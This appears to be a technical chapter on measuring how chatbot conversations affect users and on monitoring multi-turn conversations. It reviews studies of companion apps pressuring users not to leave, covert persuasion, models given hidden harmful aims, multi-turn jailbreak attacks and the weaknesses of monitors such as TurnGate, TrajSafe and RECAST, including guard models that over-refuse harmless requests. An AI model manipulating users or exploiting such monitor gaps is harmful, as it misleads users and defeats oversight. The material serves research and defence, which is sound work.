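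Suppose a user was considering five products before talking to the savings adviser and two afterwards, and says, "It narrowed my choices." The drop doesn't prove that, because an hour of thinking about money might have had the same result without the adviser. Testing the claim requires knowing how many products the user would have been considering after a different conversation, or after none. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so researchers compare groups of people, assigned at random so that the groups are otherwise alike on average.

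In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after a week of daily chats with a chatbot. Loneliness also fell in the control condition, perhaps because the study's daily check-ins felt supportive, so only the difference between the groups is evidence of the chatbot's effect. On most days, that difference favoured the chatbot.

Researchers can learn less from random assignment when the treatment is a conversation than when it is a pill or a leaflet, because each participant helps to shape the conversation. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine an experiment on political attitudes in which some people talk to a chatbot instructed to be rude. A therapist soon calms the exchange, while an internet troll insults the chatbot and the exchange escalates. Although both were assigned to the same chatbot, their characters led to very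 different conversations, and those characters may also affect the attitudes that the researcher measures afterwards.

Fresh and Shin therefore distinguish several effects that researchers often run together. The effect of assignment is

$$\tau_Z = \mathbb{E}[Y_i(z) - Y_i(z')],$$

where $Y_i(z)$ is the outcome for person $i$ under assignment $z$, such as the number of products the person is still considering. The other effects have the same form but compare two opening messages, two policies, two replies to the same history or two whole conversations.

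| Effect of | Question about the savings adviser | Does assigning users to advisers at random answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Do users who get this adviser end up with fewer options than users who get another? | Yes |
| Policy | Do this adviser's model and instructions leave users with fewer options than a neutral version would? | Yes, if the groups differ only in the policy |
| One reply | Did "Most people choose Fund A" at turn 4 remove options? | No |
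| A feature of the conversation | Does hearing about Fund A repeatedly remove options? | No |
| The conversation as it unfolded | Would this user have kept more options after a different conversation? | No |

To measure the effect of a policy, researchers also need the adviser to stay the same from the first user to the last. This condition fails if the model is updated halfway through the study or if the adviser learns from earlier users which arguments work.

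An invented example shows how a comparison within one group can mislead. Suppose that repeatedly recommending Fund A has no effect on how many options users end with. Of 200 users, 100 have already decided on the fund and end with one option whatever the adviser writes. The other 100 are browsing and end with four. The decided users keep asking about Fund A, so 80 of them hear it recommended at least three times, compared with 20 of the browsers. Users who heard it that often end with 1.6 options on average, and the rest with 3.4. An analyst comparing these averages would conclude that repetition reduces the number of options by nearly two. Comparing only users with similar transcripts would help, but some users may never mention that they had already decided.

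Fresh and Shin suggest measuring the effect of one reply by randomising within the conversation. For example, when a user asks which fund to buy, the reply could be randomly assigned to name one fund or three. Branching allows a similar comparison with simulated users, but a real person can follow only one branch. The result applies to users who reach that point in the conversation. It also reflects every difference between the two replies, including length and tone, so it doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning alternatives.

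A trial could show that the adviser narrows users' choices on average, but not that it narrowed a particular user's. An average loss of half an option could mean that half the users lost one each, or that one in eight lost four and the rest lost none.

### What logs of real use show

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone might ask an assistant to draft a public comment on a plan to clear a forest, then submit a comment that misstates their view.

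A chat rarely shows what the user values or goes on to do, so the study mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. The most common severe form was severe potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 contained signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Potential for disempowerment was more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

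Some users asked Claude for complete romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. They appeared to send the messages almost word for word. This is disempowering if the messages misrepresented them, but not if they only wanted help with the wording. A few users later returned and expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me", which showed that the messages had misrepresented them. These cases are good evidence of harm, but the researchers could find only those that users mentioned to Claude.

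For privacy reasons, the researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they could not follow a change that took weeks. The figures are therefore not a count of people harmed, and the number harmed could be higher.

Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate. The increase might be due to new models, a change in who submitted ratings, or a change in how much people trusted the assistant. Users also gave the conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so an evaluator can't take approval as a sign that a conversation left the user better off.

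*Bowling with ChatGPT* tracks individuals over a much longer period, using the ChatGPT histories of 300 people who had been active for almost two years on average. GPT-4o labelled whether each reply ended with a follow-up question or request, and whether the user went along with it. Users went along with one in 18.3% of turns and did not in 24.6%, while the remaining 57.1% of turns contained none. Users therefore went along with about 43% of the follow-up questions and requests.

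Much of what the paper calls steering is harmless. If the assistant asks how old a child is and the parent answers "four", that counts as successful steering. The labels are also only moderately reliable, matching human annotators' labels on 75% of a sample.

After the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of conversations in which the user followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50%. The assistant also made more suggestions in this period, and the conversations in which users followed one grew longer. Either change could raise the share even if users were no more likely to follow any given suggestion. For example, if users follow a suggestion in 10% of turns, they do so at least once in 41% of five-turn conversations and 65% of ten-turn conversations.

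Users followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions in 42.3% of conversations in which they treated it as a companion and 25.3% of those in which they treated it as an adviser. They rejected every suggestion in another 55.6% of the adviser conversations. People who want advice may therefore resist being led more than people who want company, although the two groups also talk about different things.

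Users' own habits can also limit what they get from an assistant. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) examined about 140,000 chatbot sessions by 7,955 users from 2023 and 2024, and separated what each opening message asked for from how the user phrased it. Users kept bringing new kinds of task, roughly two for every three sessions, but settled on two to four ways of phrasing a request within about five sessions. Someone used to asking "Which fund should I buy?" may therefore keep getting one name, even from an assistant that would compare several if asked.

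Users who wrote a word or phrase in their first five sessions were 5.7 to 49.4 times as likely as other users to write it in later sessions. The obvious explanation is that people have lasting habits, such as writing "please". Zhu and colleagues tried to allow for this by giving each user a separate baseline in their statistical model. But each user has only one set of first sessions, so the model can't fully separate the effect of early use from a lasting habit. The researchers acknowledge that they can't establish cause from their data.

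The habits weren't permanent, either. Among 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, phrasing became about as varied as a new user's.

### Goodbyes and the option to leave

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations with each app, exchanging four messages before saying goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never used such pressure in the test.

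These figures describe the apps, not their effect on people. To measure that effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, then randomly assigned the companion's reply to the goodbye.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average messages the person then sent | Average seconds the person stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |
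| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to leave | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| Begs the user not to go | 0.93 | 42 |

Each person received a randomly chosen reply, so this experiment identifies the effect of a single reply. All five kinds of pressure kept people in the conversation longer than a plain goodbye did. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or to object, and the researchers found no sign that they stayed for enjoyment. In a sample of conversations that continued after a pressuring reply, 75.4% of people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 42.8% were polite about it.

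Participants could always end the conversation with a button on the screen, and the most effective reply delayed them by less than a minute and a half on average. The study had told them to say goodbye, and people with a real reason to leave might have been harder to delay. Another experiment found that the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app, so pressure that lengthens one conversation could reduce use over a year.

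### A month of daily conversations

The longest of these experiments on emotional effects followed 981 people for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers asked each person to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

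On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks but socialised slightly less with other people. Neither change is good evidence of an effect of chatbots, because every participant used one. Fang and colleagues point out that the season or the holidays could have caused both changes.

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. But the researchers did not assign how long each person used it, and daily averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes. The analysis adjusts for how lonely people were at the start but can't adjust for later events, such as a participant falling out with a friend in the second week, feeling lonelier and talking to the chatbot more as a result.

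Even the comparison between voice and text is less reliable than random assignment suggests. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found less emotional dependence among people who used a neutral or expressive voice than among those who used text. But voice also increased the time spent, from an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text to 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the expressive one. If longer chats increase dependence, the adjustment removes part of the effect of voice. A company deciding whether to add a voice feature needs the unadjusted difference, because its users will also be free to talk for longer.

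*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports another outcome of the same trial. At the beginning and end, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal matters with another person or with an AI.

| Assigned topic | Change in preference for humans | Change in preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Anything they liked | −5.4% | +9.5% |
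| Impersonal | little change | little change |

The missing control group matters less here because people with impersonal topics provide a comparison. Topics were assigned at random, so the table is good evidence that a month of ordinary personal conversations can change whom people say they would turn to, even when ChatGPT has no instructions to act as a companion.

It is harder to judge whether the change is harmful. Participants who discussed personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who talked about anything they liked, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Someone can apparently become more willing to confide in an AI without feeling a greater need for it. Shi and colleagues fear a self-reinforcing process in which good experiences with AI lead people to confide in it more and in friends less. The trial supports the first step, a change in stated preference, but people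 may not act on such preferences, and it is not known whether the participants went on to confide less in their friends.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) tested whether a chatbot's small, repeated attempts at persuasion add up to change people's minds. The experiment involved 3,160 people. When a certain economic policy came up in conversation, the chatbot argued against the user's view of it without revealing that it was trying to persuade. They report that eight weeks of this shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21.

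The second figure shows that a single conversation could change views on this policy substantially, and that the survey could detect the change. If the researchers had tested only the covert chatbot, its result could have been explained by firmly held views or an insensitive survey.

In this case, covert steering hardly accumulated. One experiment on one policy can't settle whether it does in general, but it is a good reason not to assume that a slight push in each reply will add up to a large effect on users. The result is consistent with the models described earlier in which beliefs drift back unless the feedback is strong enough, although the experiment did not test those models.

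This result does not show that covertness makes persuasion fail. The open conversation was devoted to persuasion, whereas the covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to arise, so people may have encountered far more argument in the single conversation than in many weeks of ordinary chat. The 1-point effect of being assigned the covert chatbot is also an average over people who raised the topic often and people who hardly did. The average would be 1 point, for example, if one user in ten discussed the policy at length and moved by 10 points while nobody else moved.

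Steering could be more effective on personal decisions than on political opinions. People hear about economic policy from newspapers, relatives and politicians, and these may offset what a chatbot tells them. Someone choosing a pension or wondering whether to leave a partner may discuss it with nobody else. That person will also raise the subject often, so the chatbot doesn't have to wait for it to come up. One conversation may be enough if the person signs an agreement at the end of it. In the shopping experiments by Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro described earlier, a chatbot's promotion of sponsored books worked well, and most people did not notice it. Covert steering may therefore work well on choices that people make on the spot without firm views, but poorly on opinions they already hold. Comparing the book experiments with the political one can't confirm this, because they also differ in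 subject and length.

The covert chatbot also argued against what users believed, whereas the delusional spirals that worry psychiatrists involve chatbots that agree with users. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, the user and the chatbot reinforced each other, so an experiment in which the chatbot opposed the user's beliefs is weak evidence about that process.

A small average effect also cannot rule out serious harm to a few people. If one person in 1,000 were vulnerable to a spiral, a study of 3,160 people would include about three of them. If the views of all three shifted by 50 points and nobody else's changed, the average would move by only about 0.05 points. Researchers would have to recruit vulnerable people specifically, and it would be wrong to give them a chatbot designed to do harm. They could instead randomly assign participants to either the existing product or a version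 with a protective change, such as regular suggestions to talk to a friend, and compare the results.

The savings adviser's developer should therefore worry first about the conversation in which a user decides, especially if the adviser earns a commission. The developer should also test the effects of slight bias over several weeks, but shouldn't assume that they add up.

### Why a transcript cannot show a person's state

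Estimating the effect on a user from the transcript alone would cost much less than measuring it with participants. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested how well this works. They had 1,035 people choose an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and rate a related belief from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the belief was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. The participants then discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the belief again. The researchers randomly assigned GPT-4o a harmful hidden aim, a benevolent one or none, and randomly varied whether it knew personal details about the participant.

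The researchers first applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion to the transcripts. Nearly all the scores were unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved. The exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, which had a correlation of only 0.14 with the change. Most of these methods are meant to detect manipulative language and may still do so, but beliefs often moved without such language and often stayed the same when it was used.

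Shen and colleagues then asked four language models to predict each person's second rating from the transcript and the first rating. The predicted and actual changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, so the conversations contained some information about belief change, but even a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between people. Beliefs moved by about 16 points on average, in either direction, so always predicting no change would give an average error of about 16 points. The best model's average error was 14.3 points, while Llama 3.1 70B did slightly worse than predicting no change. Adding the participants' demographic details and personality scores made no consistent difference.

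In ordinary use, an evaluator would not have the first rating. The study measured beliefs right after the conversation, so the models were not predicting whether a change would last.

Better models may narrow this gap, but some of the missing information is not in the transcript. Suppose three users of the savings adviser each type "OK, I'll go with Fund A" after identical conversations. The first had decided on Fund A the day before, the adviser persuaded the second, and the third wants to end the chat and will buy nothing. No judge could tell these users apart by reading the transcripts.

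The experiments above include examples of this problem. Many people who kept writing to the companion after saying goodbye were trying to leave politely, although their message count would suggest interest. In the 28-day trial, longer daily use was associated with a steeper rise in emotional dependence among people assigned impersonal topics than among those who could talk about anything. An evaluator who searched transcripts for emotional language might therefore miss some of the most dependent users.

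Asking users directly provides some of the missing information, which is one reason psychiatrists want evidence from users as well as text. But users can misreport their own state, and they may not know why they changed their minds. In the example, the developer could identify the user who had already chosen Fund A by asking before the conversation, and the user who bought nothing by checking the transaction log. Neither check would show whether the persuaded user would also have chosen Fund A after talking to a neutral adviser. To estimate how often that happens, the developer needs a second group of users who talk to a neutral adviser.

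## Spotting a bad path before it ends

The experiments in the previous section measured the effects of completed conversations. A monitor has to judge where a conversation is heading from its first few turns, while it is still going on. Raising an alarm early may interrupt someone who has done nothing wrong, but waiting risks letting the harm happen first.

### The decision at each turn

Three quantities describe how well a monitor handles this choice:

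- *Time to detection* is the number of turns between the start of the trouble and the alarm.
- *False alarms per conversation* is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor raises at least one alarm.
- The *last useful turn* is the last turn at which stepping in still prevents the harm.

The last turn at which a monitor can act in time depends partly on whether it reads replies before or after the user does. For example, the savings adviser's third recommendation to put 20% in Fund A takes the fund past the 50% limit. A monitor that checks replies before delivery can still step in at turn 3, but one that reads them only afterwards must raise the alarm at turn 2, when the fund holds 40%.

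*THRD* (2026), a defence against multi-turn attacks, assesses the latest reply after the user has received it if the conversation looks risky or has gone on for a while. The result affects the decision at the next turn. The reasoning is that one partly helpful reply rarely completes an attack but does show where the conversation is heading. Because this check runs after delivery, it can't stop a reply that does complete an attack.

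Some warning signs are also slow to appear. One signal in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* measures whether the assistant is refusing less often than before. It covers six turns by default, so it needs at least six turns after the decline begins to detect it.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations:

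| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad conversations | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 harmless conversations | 1,998 | 97,902 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms, or about 4%, are right. For half the alarms to be right, the monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than 0.09% of harmless conversations. On a service that attracts attackers, where 1 conversation in 20 might be bad, 70% of the same monitor's alarms would be right.

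Whether 4% is good enough depends on what the monitor does next. It raises about 22 false alarms for each correct one, so stepping in is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents is more than 22 times as bad as interrupting a harmless conversation. That may be true if the monitor asks a polite question, but it is much less likely if it closes the account.

A slower second check can examine the flagged conversations. If it confirms 90% of the correct alarms and only 5% of the false ones, 81 bad conversations and about 100 harmless ones remain flagged, so 45% of the remaining alarms are correct. In practice the second check may do worse, because it is more likely to wrongly flag a harmless conversation that the first monitor also wrongly flagged than other harmless conversations.

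### Blocking the reply that completes the harm

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, built a monitor called TurnGate for users who spread a harmful aim over several innocent-looking questions. TurnGate reads the history and the assistant's proposed reply, then either delivers the reply or replaces it with a refusal. Its target is the first turn at which the user would have enough information to carry out the aim $g$:

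$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{the history } h_t \text{ and the reply } y_t \text{ together suffice for } g\}.$$

Whether a conversation becomes dangerous depends on the assistant as well as the user. The same questions may never lead to anything dangerous if the assistant's replies stay general.

TurnGate's training data included 8,000 conversations in which a program pursued harmful aims in chemistry and computer security, adapting its questions to the answers it received. A judge model marked the turn at which the answers had provided enough information to achieve the harmful aim. The researchers paired these conversations with 8,000 harmless ones that used similar technical vocabulary. They trained TurnGate, a model with 4 billion parameters, first on the correct decision at each turn and then with rewards for good timing.

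| Monitor | Harmless conversations left alone | Harmful: blocked at the completing reply | Harmful: blocked earlier | Harmful: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |
| Same base model, trained on one label per conversation | 60.9% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading the replies too | 82.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
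| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

The model trained on one label per conversation missed the least harm, but it blocked 39% of the harmless conversations. It had learned which conversations were suspicious but not when they became dangerous. Access to the replies isn't enough by itself either, since the untrained GPT-5.2 monitor missed more harm with them than without them.

An early block still prevents the harm in a hostile conversation, so if early blocks are included, TurnGate stopped 82.3% of these conversations in time. The paper counts early blocks as errors because an innocent user might have asked the same first questions. The harmless conversations are a more direct test of how often innocent users get blocked, and TurnGate blocked 16.6% of them. At these rates, if only 1 conversation in 1,000 were harmful, about 1 block in 200 would be correct. The rate of false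 blocks would probably be lower for ordinary users, since few of them ask about anything resembling an attack.

One of the harmless test conversations was about the sociology of drug trafficking. Three other monitors blocked it, one at each of turns 1, 2 and 3, while TurnGate let it finish.

TurnGate did worse on unfamiliar subjects. It missed 50.3% of harmful security conversations after training only on chemistry, compared with 20.8% after training on security. When the attacking program could go back and try another line of questions, its success rate rose from 26% after one round of five attempts to nearly 68% after five rounds. A developer therefore needs to count blocked attempts across all of a user's conversations, because a user who has been blocked 20 times is much more suspicious than one who has been blocked once.

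### Stepping in without refusing

Blocking is a crude response when most alarms are false. TrajSafe, the monitor in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, reads the user's message before the assistant answers and can instead instruct the assistant on how to reply. Its actions fall into five families. In this invented example, a user asks the savings adviser for help moving an elderly relative's money.

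| Family | What the adviser does |
|---|---|
| Engage | Answers normally, perhaps adding that the relative must agree |
| Probe | Asks whether the user has legal authority to act for the relative |
| Shape | Explains in general terms how such authority works |
| Divert | Suggests that the user and the relative visit the bank together |
| Hard refuse | Declines to help |

During training, TrajSafe tried different actions from the same point in a conversation. Half of its reward depended on how harmless the resulting conversation was. The other half depended on restraint, with full credit for staying silent when the user's aim was harmless and for stepping in once or twice when it wasn't.

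The researchers tested it on HarmAmp, their collection of 432 malicious and 446 harmless scenarios. They kept a malicious scenario only if it needed at least three stages and the assistant's help went beyond what a web search would provide. Qwen3 4B gave harmful help in 0.8% of malicious scenarios when the user asked for everything at once, and in 42.4% when a simulated user worked through the stages.

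The table covers the 132 malicious and 146 harmless scenarios held back for testing. The guard model is gpt-oss-safeguard, set to check the user's messages.

| Assistant | Harmful help: no monitor / guard model / TrajSafe | Harmless requests refused: no monitor / guard model / TrajSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4% / 29.5% / 9.8% | 8.9% / 55.5% / 11.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42.4% / 14.4% / 0.8% | 21.2% / 62.3% / 21.9% |
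| GPT-5 mini | 14.4% / 6.1% / 0.8% | 12.3% / 53.4% / 15.1% |

TrajSafe greatly reduced harmful help while causing few extra refusals. The 0.8% is one conversation out of 132, so the true rate could be above 3%. TrajSafe stepped in at about 5% of turns in harmless conversations. In five-turn conversations, that would affect 5% to 25% of harmless users, depending on how much the interventions cluster in the same conversations, but most of these users would still get an answer.

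In one test, a simulated parent alternated between asking about ordinary parental controls and how to secretly read a teenager's messages. TrajSafe intervened only at the two turns about secret reading, although all five turns concerned the same ability.

The monitor increased the average time per turn from 9.6 to 12.9 seconds, compared with 18.3 for the guard model. On scenarios from a separate benchmark, it cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful help from 73.1% to 15.4%. However, the tests used only simulated malicious users, none of them adapted to evade TrajSafe.

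### Forecasting a later failure

*Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents RECAST, a program that tries to raise an alarm before any reply is unsafe. After each turn, RECAST estimates the chances that the first unsafe reply will come one, two or three turns later, or not within three turns. It raises an alarm when the first three chances add up to more than a threshold. For example, estimates of 10%, 20% and 30% add up to 60%, which would trigger an alarm at a threshold of 50%.

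RECAST warned of 88.3% of failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, and raised false alarms in 12.3% of harmless conversations. Raising the threshold from 30% to 70% reduced false alarms from 18.6% to 9.8%, but also reduced the share of failures it warned of from 91.8% to 85.7% and the average warning from 3.32 turns to 2.07. The 3.32-turn average at the 30% threshold means some alarms came more than three turns before the failure. Those alarms were wrong to predict a failure within three turns, although the conversations did eventually fail.

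Longer conversations gave RECAST more evidence, but also more chances to raise a false alarm. It warned of 79.4% of failures in conversations of at most three turns and 93.2% in those of at least eight, while its false alarm rate rose from 5.3% to 19.3%. The false alarm rate also varied by subject, from 2.4% for misinformation and hate to 24.6% for privacy, so with one threshold for all subjects, some users would face many more false alarms than others.

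RECAST's forecasting performance on recorded conversations was a poor guide to how well it protected live ones. Averaged over four attack methods and three older models, attacks succeeded 71.5% of the time without a defence and 45.9% with RECAST. If RECAST had warned of 88.3% of the successful attacks and each warning had stopped the attack, the rate would have fallen to about 8%. Unfamiliar attacks can't fully explain this gap, because one method that RECAST had trained on still succeeded against GPT-4o 47.8% of the time. *THRD*, which doesn't forecast, did about as well as RECAST, with an attack success rate of 45.7%. Forecasting adds only about 0.05 seconds per turn, and combining it with a guard model lowered the success rate to 40.4%.

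### A near-perfect score that measured length

A conversation classifier can get an excellent score for reasons unrelated to risk. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) tried to use the shape of a conversation to predict whether an attack would succeed. They represented each message as a point in a mathematical space and measured the path through the points, including its length and how direct it was.

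Their classifier reached an *AUROC* of 0.991. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case (here, a successful attack) higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The 7,525 attacks in the study ran for at most eight turns. Successful attacks stopped as soon as they worked, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones used all eight. The classifier therefore relied mostly on the number of turns. Removing that number from its inputs made no difference, because the length of the path provided nearly the same information.

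A live monitor doesn't have access to the conversation's final length. At turn 3, the conversation could end at turn 4 or turn 8.

When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations with at least six, AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns, it was 0.61, which is better than guessing but weak. Of the attacks that the six-turn classifier predicted would succeed, about 30% did, compared with 22% of all attacks in that sample. All the conversations were attacks, so the study didn't test whether the method distinguishes attackers from ordinary users.

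The same problem affects an older collection of 1,800 conversations called CoSafe. According to *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, every gradual attack in it has three user messages and every other conversation has one, so counting messages separates the two groups perfectly.

### How matched harmless conversations expose the problem

A tester can pair each harmful conversation with a harmless one of the same length, on the same topic and with similar wording. A monitor that relies on length or topic as a shortcut then does no better than chance.

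*Stateful Guardrails* applied this test to its own method. The method combines three signals: how far the conversation has moved from its opening aim, how much sensitive information about people or organisations has accumulated, and whether the assistant is refusing less. A weighted sum of the signals had an AUROC of only 0.60 on 1,200 eight-turn conversations, half of them harmless twins. At a threshold meant to catch 90% of the harmful conversations, it flagged two thirds of the twins.

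The sum did worst on conversations in which a user gradually collected facts about a person. Its AUROC there was 0.16, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The matched harmless conversations were about public figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, and they contained more names and places than the harmful ones. The program counted these as sensitive disclosures, so it tended to rate the harmless conversations as riskier.

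A small neural network trained on the same signals and on features such as reply length did much better. It had an AUROC of 0.993, flagged 0.8% of the twins, and raised the alarm with an average of 1.83 turns left. But when the researchers left one type of attack out of training and then tested the network on it, AUROC averaged only about 0.65. Another version, which used only the first signal, ranked every harmful conversation above every harmless one but still flagged all the harmless ones, because its alarm threshold was below all their scores. A report on a monitor should therefore give both the AUROC and the false alarm rate at the threshold the developer will use.

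Twins also show how early a monitor can reasonably raise an alarm. In one pair from Lin and colleagues, both users discussed preventing car theft for four turns, and RECAST gave both conversations a risk of 11% or less. At turn 5 one user started looking for weaknesses to exploit, and RECAST's estimate for that conversation rose to 85%. If two conversations are identical for four turns, no monitor can flag only one of them by then. A monitor that separates twins like Lin's earlier must be using some accidental difference between them.

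Because twins are deliberately difficult, they trigger alarms more often than ordinary conversations would, so the tester also needs a large sample of ordinary conversations to estimate how often ordinary users would trigger one. A useful check before testing any monitor is to train a simple classifier on only the length and opening message of each conversation. If that classifier does well, the collection needs better twins.

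### When the assistant does the steering

The monitors described so far look for users with harmful aims. With the savings adviser, the user may ask only sensible questions while the adviser steers them towards a fund that pays a commission.

*CompanionSafe* comes closest to testing this. A simulated user talks to a model that plays a friend or partner, and a judge identifies the first offending reply. Averaged over ten models, the share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8% with one turn to 28.1% with seven. In the unsafe seven-turn conversations, the first offending reply came at turn 1 in 16% of cases, at turns 2 or 3 in 40%, at turns 4 or 5 in 28%, and at turns 6 or 7 in 16%.

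General guard models were nearly useless at identifying harms within the relationship. The researchers scored monitors from 0 to 100 with *F1*, which is high only if a monitor finds most cases and most of its alarms are right. Monitors had to name the harm correctly, so a guard that flagged a manipulative reply as some other harm got no credit. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard scored zero on manipulation, control, infidelity and disregard for the user, even when given a description of these categories. CompanionGuard, trained on such failures, scored 78 on control, 76 on infidelity, 46 on manipulation and 24 on disregard. When monitors only had to separate safe replies from unsafe ones, CompanionGuard was right 73.5% of the time, barely ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 72.0%.

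So a monitor can learn to catch some misconduct by the assistant, but manipulation remains hard to detect. Even this test is easier than the savings adviser's case, because the simulated users were told to press for the harmful behaviour. Their messages may have given the monitor clues that an ordinary customer's would not.

Monitors built for hostile requests are poorly suited to detecting steering. TurnGate checks for information that would let a user do harm, and a list of reasons to buy Fund A contains none. TrajSafe acts before the reply is written, and it was penalised in training for intervening when the user's aim was harmless, as it is here. Measuring drift from the opening topic wouldn't help much either, because a conversation that narrows from savings to one fund is still about savings.

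Parts of these designs could still be useful. A monitor could hold each reply as TurnGate does, but check whether the user is about to commit money without having heard of an alternative. The temporal-logic monitors described earlier can express that rule. The last useful turn is then the one before the user commits, when the monitor can add an alternative to the reply. A false alarm adds only one sentence for the user to read, so a low share of correct alarms is much easier to accept than when the monitor responds with a refusal.

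To test for steering, the tester also needs a different kind of twin conversations. These should differ only in whether the adviser earns a commission, as in the test plan's fixed scripts, whereas the twins for hostile requests differ in what the user wants.

Attackers may be only 1 user in 1,000, but an adviser that favours Fund A may do so with everyone who asks about funds. If a reliable monitor flags half of all conversations, the developer should correct the adviser instead of interrupting its users one at a time.
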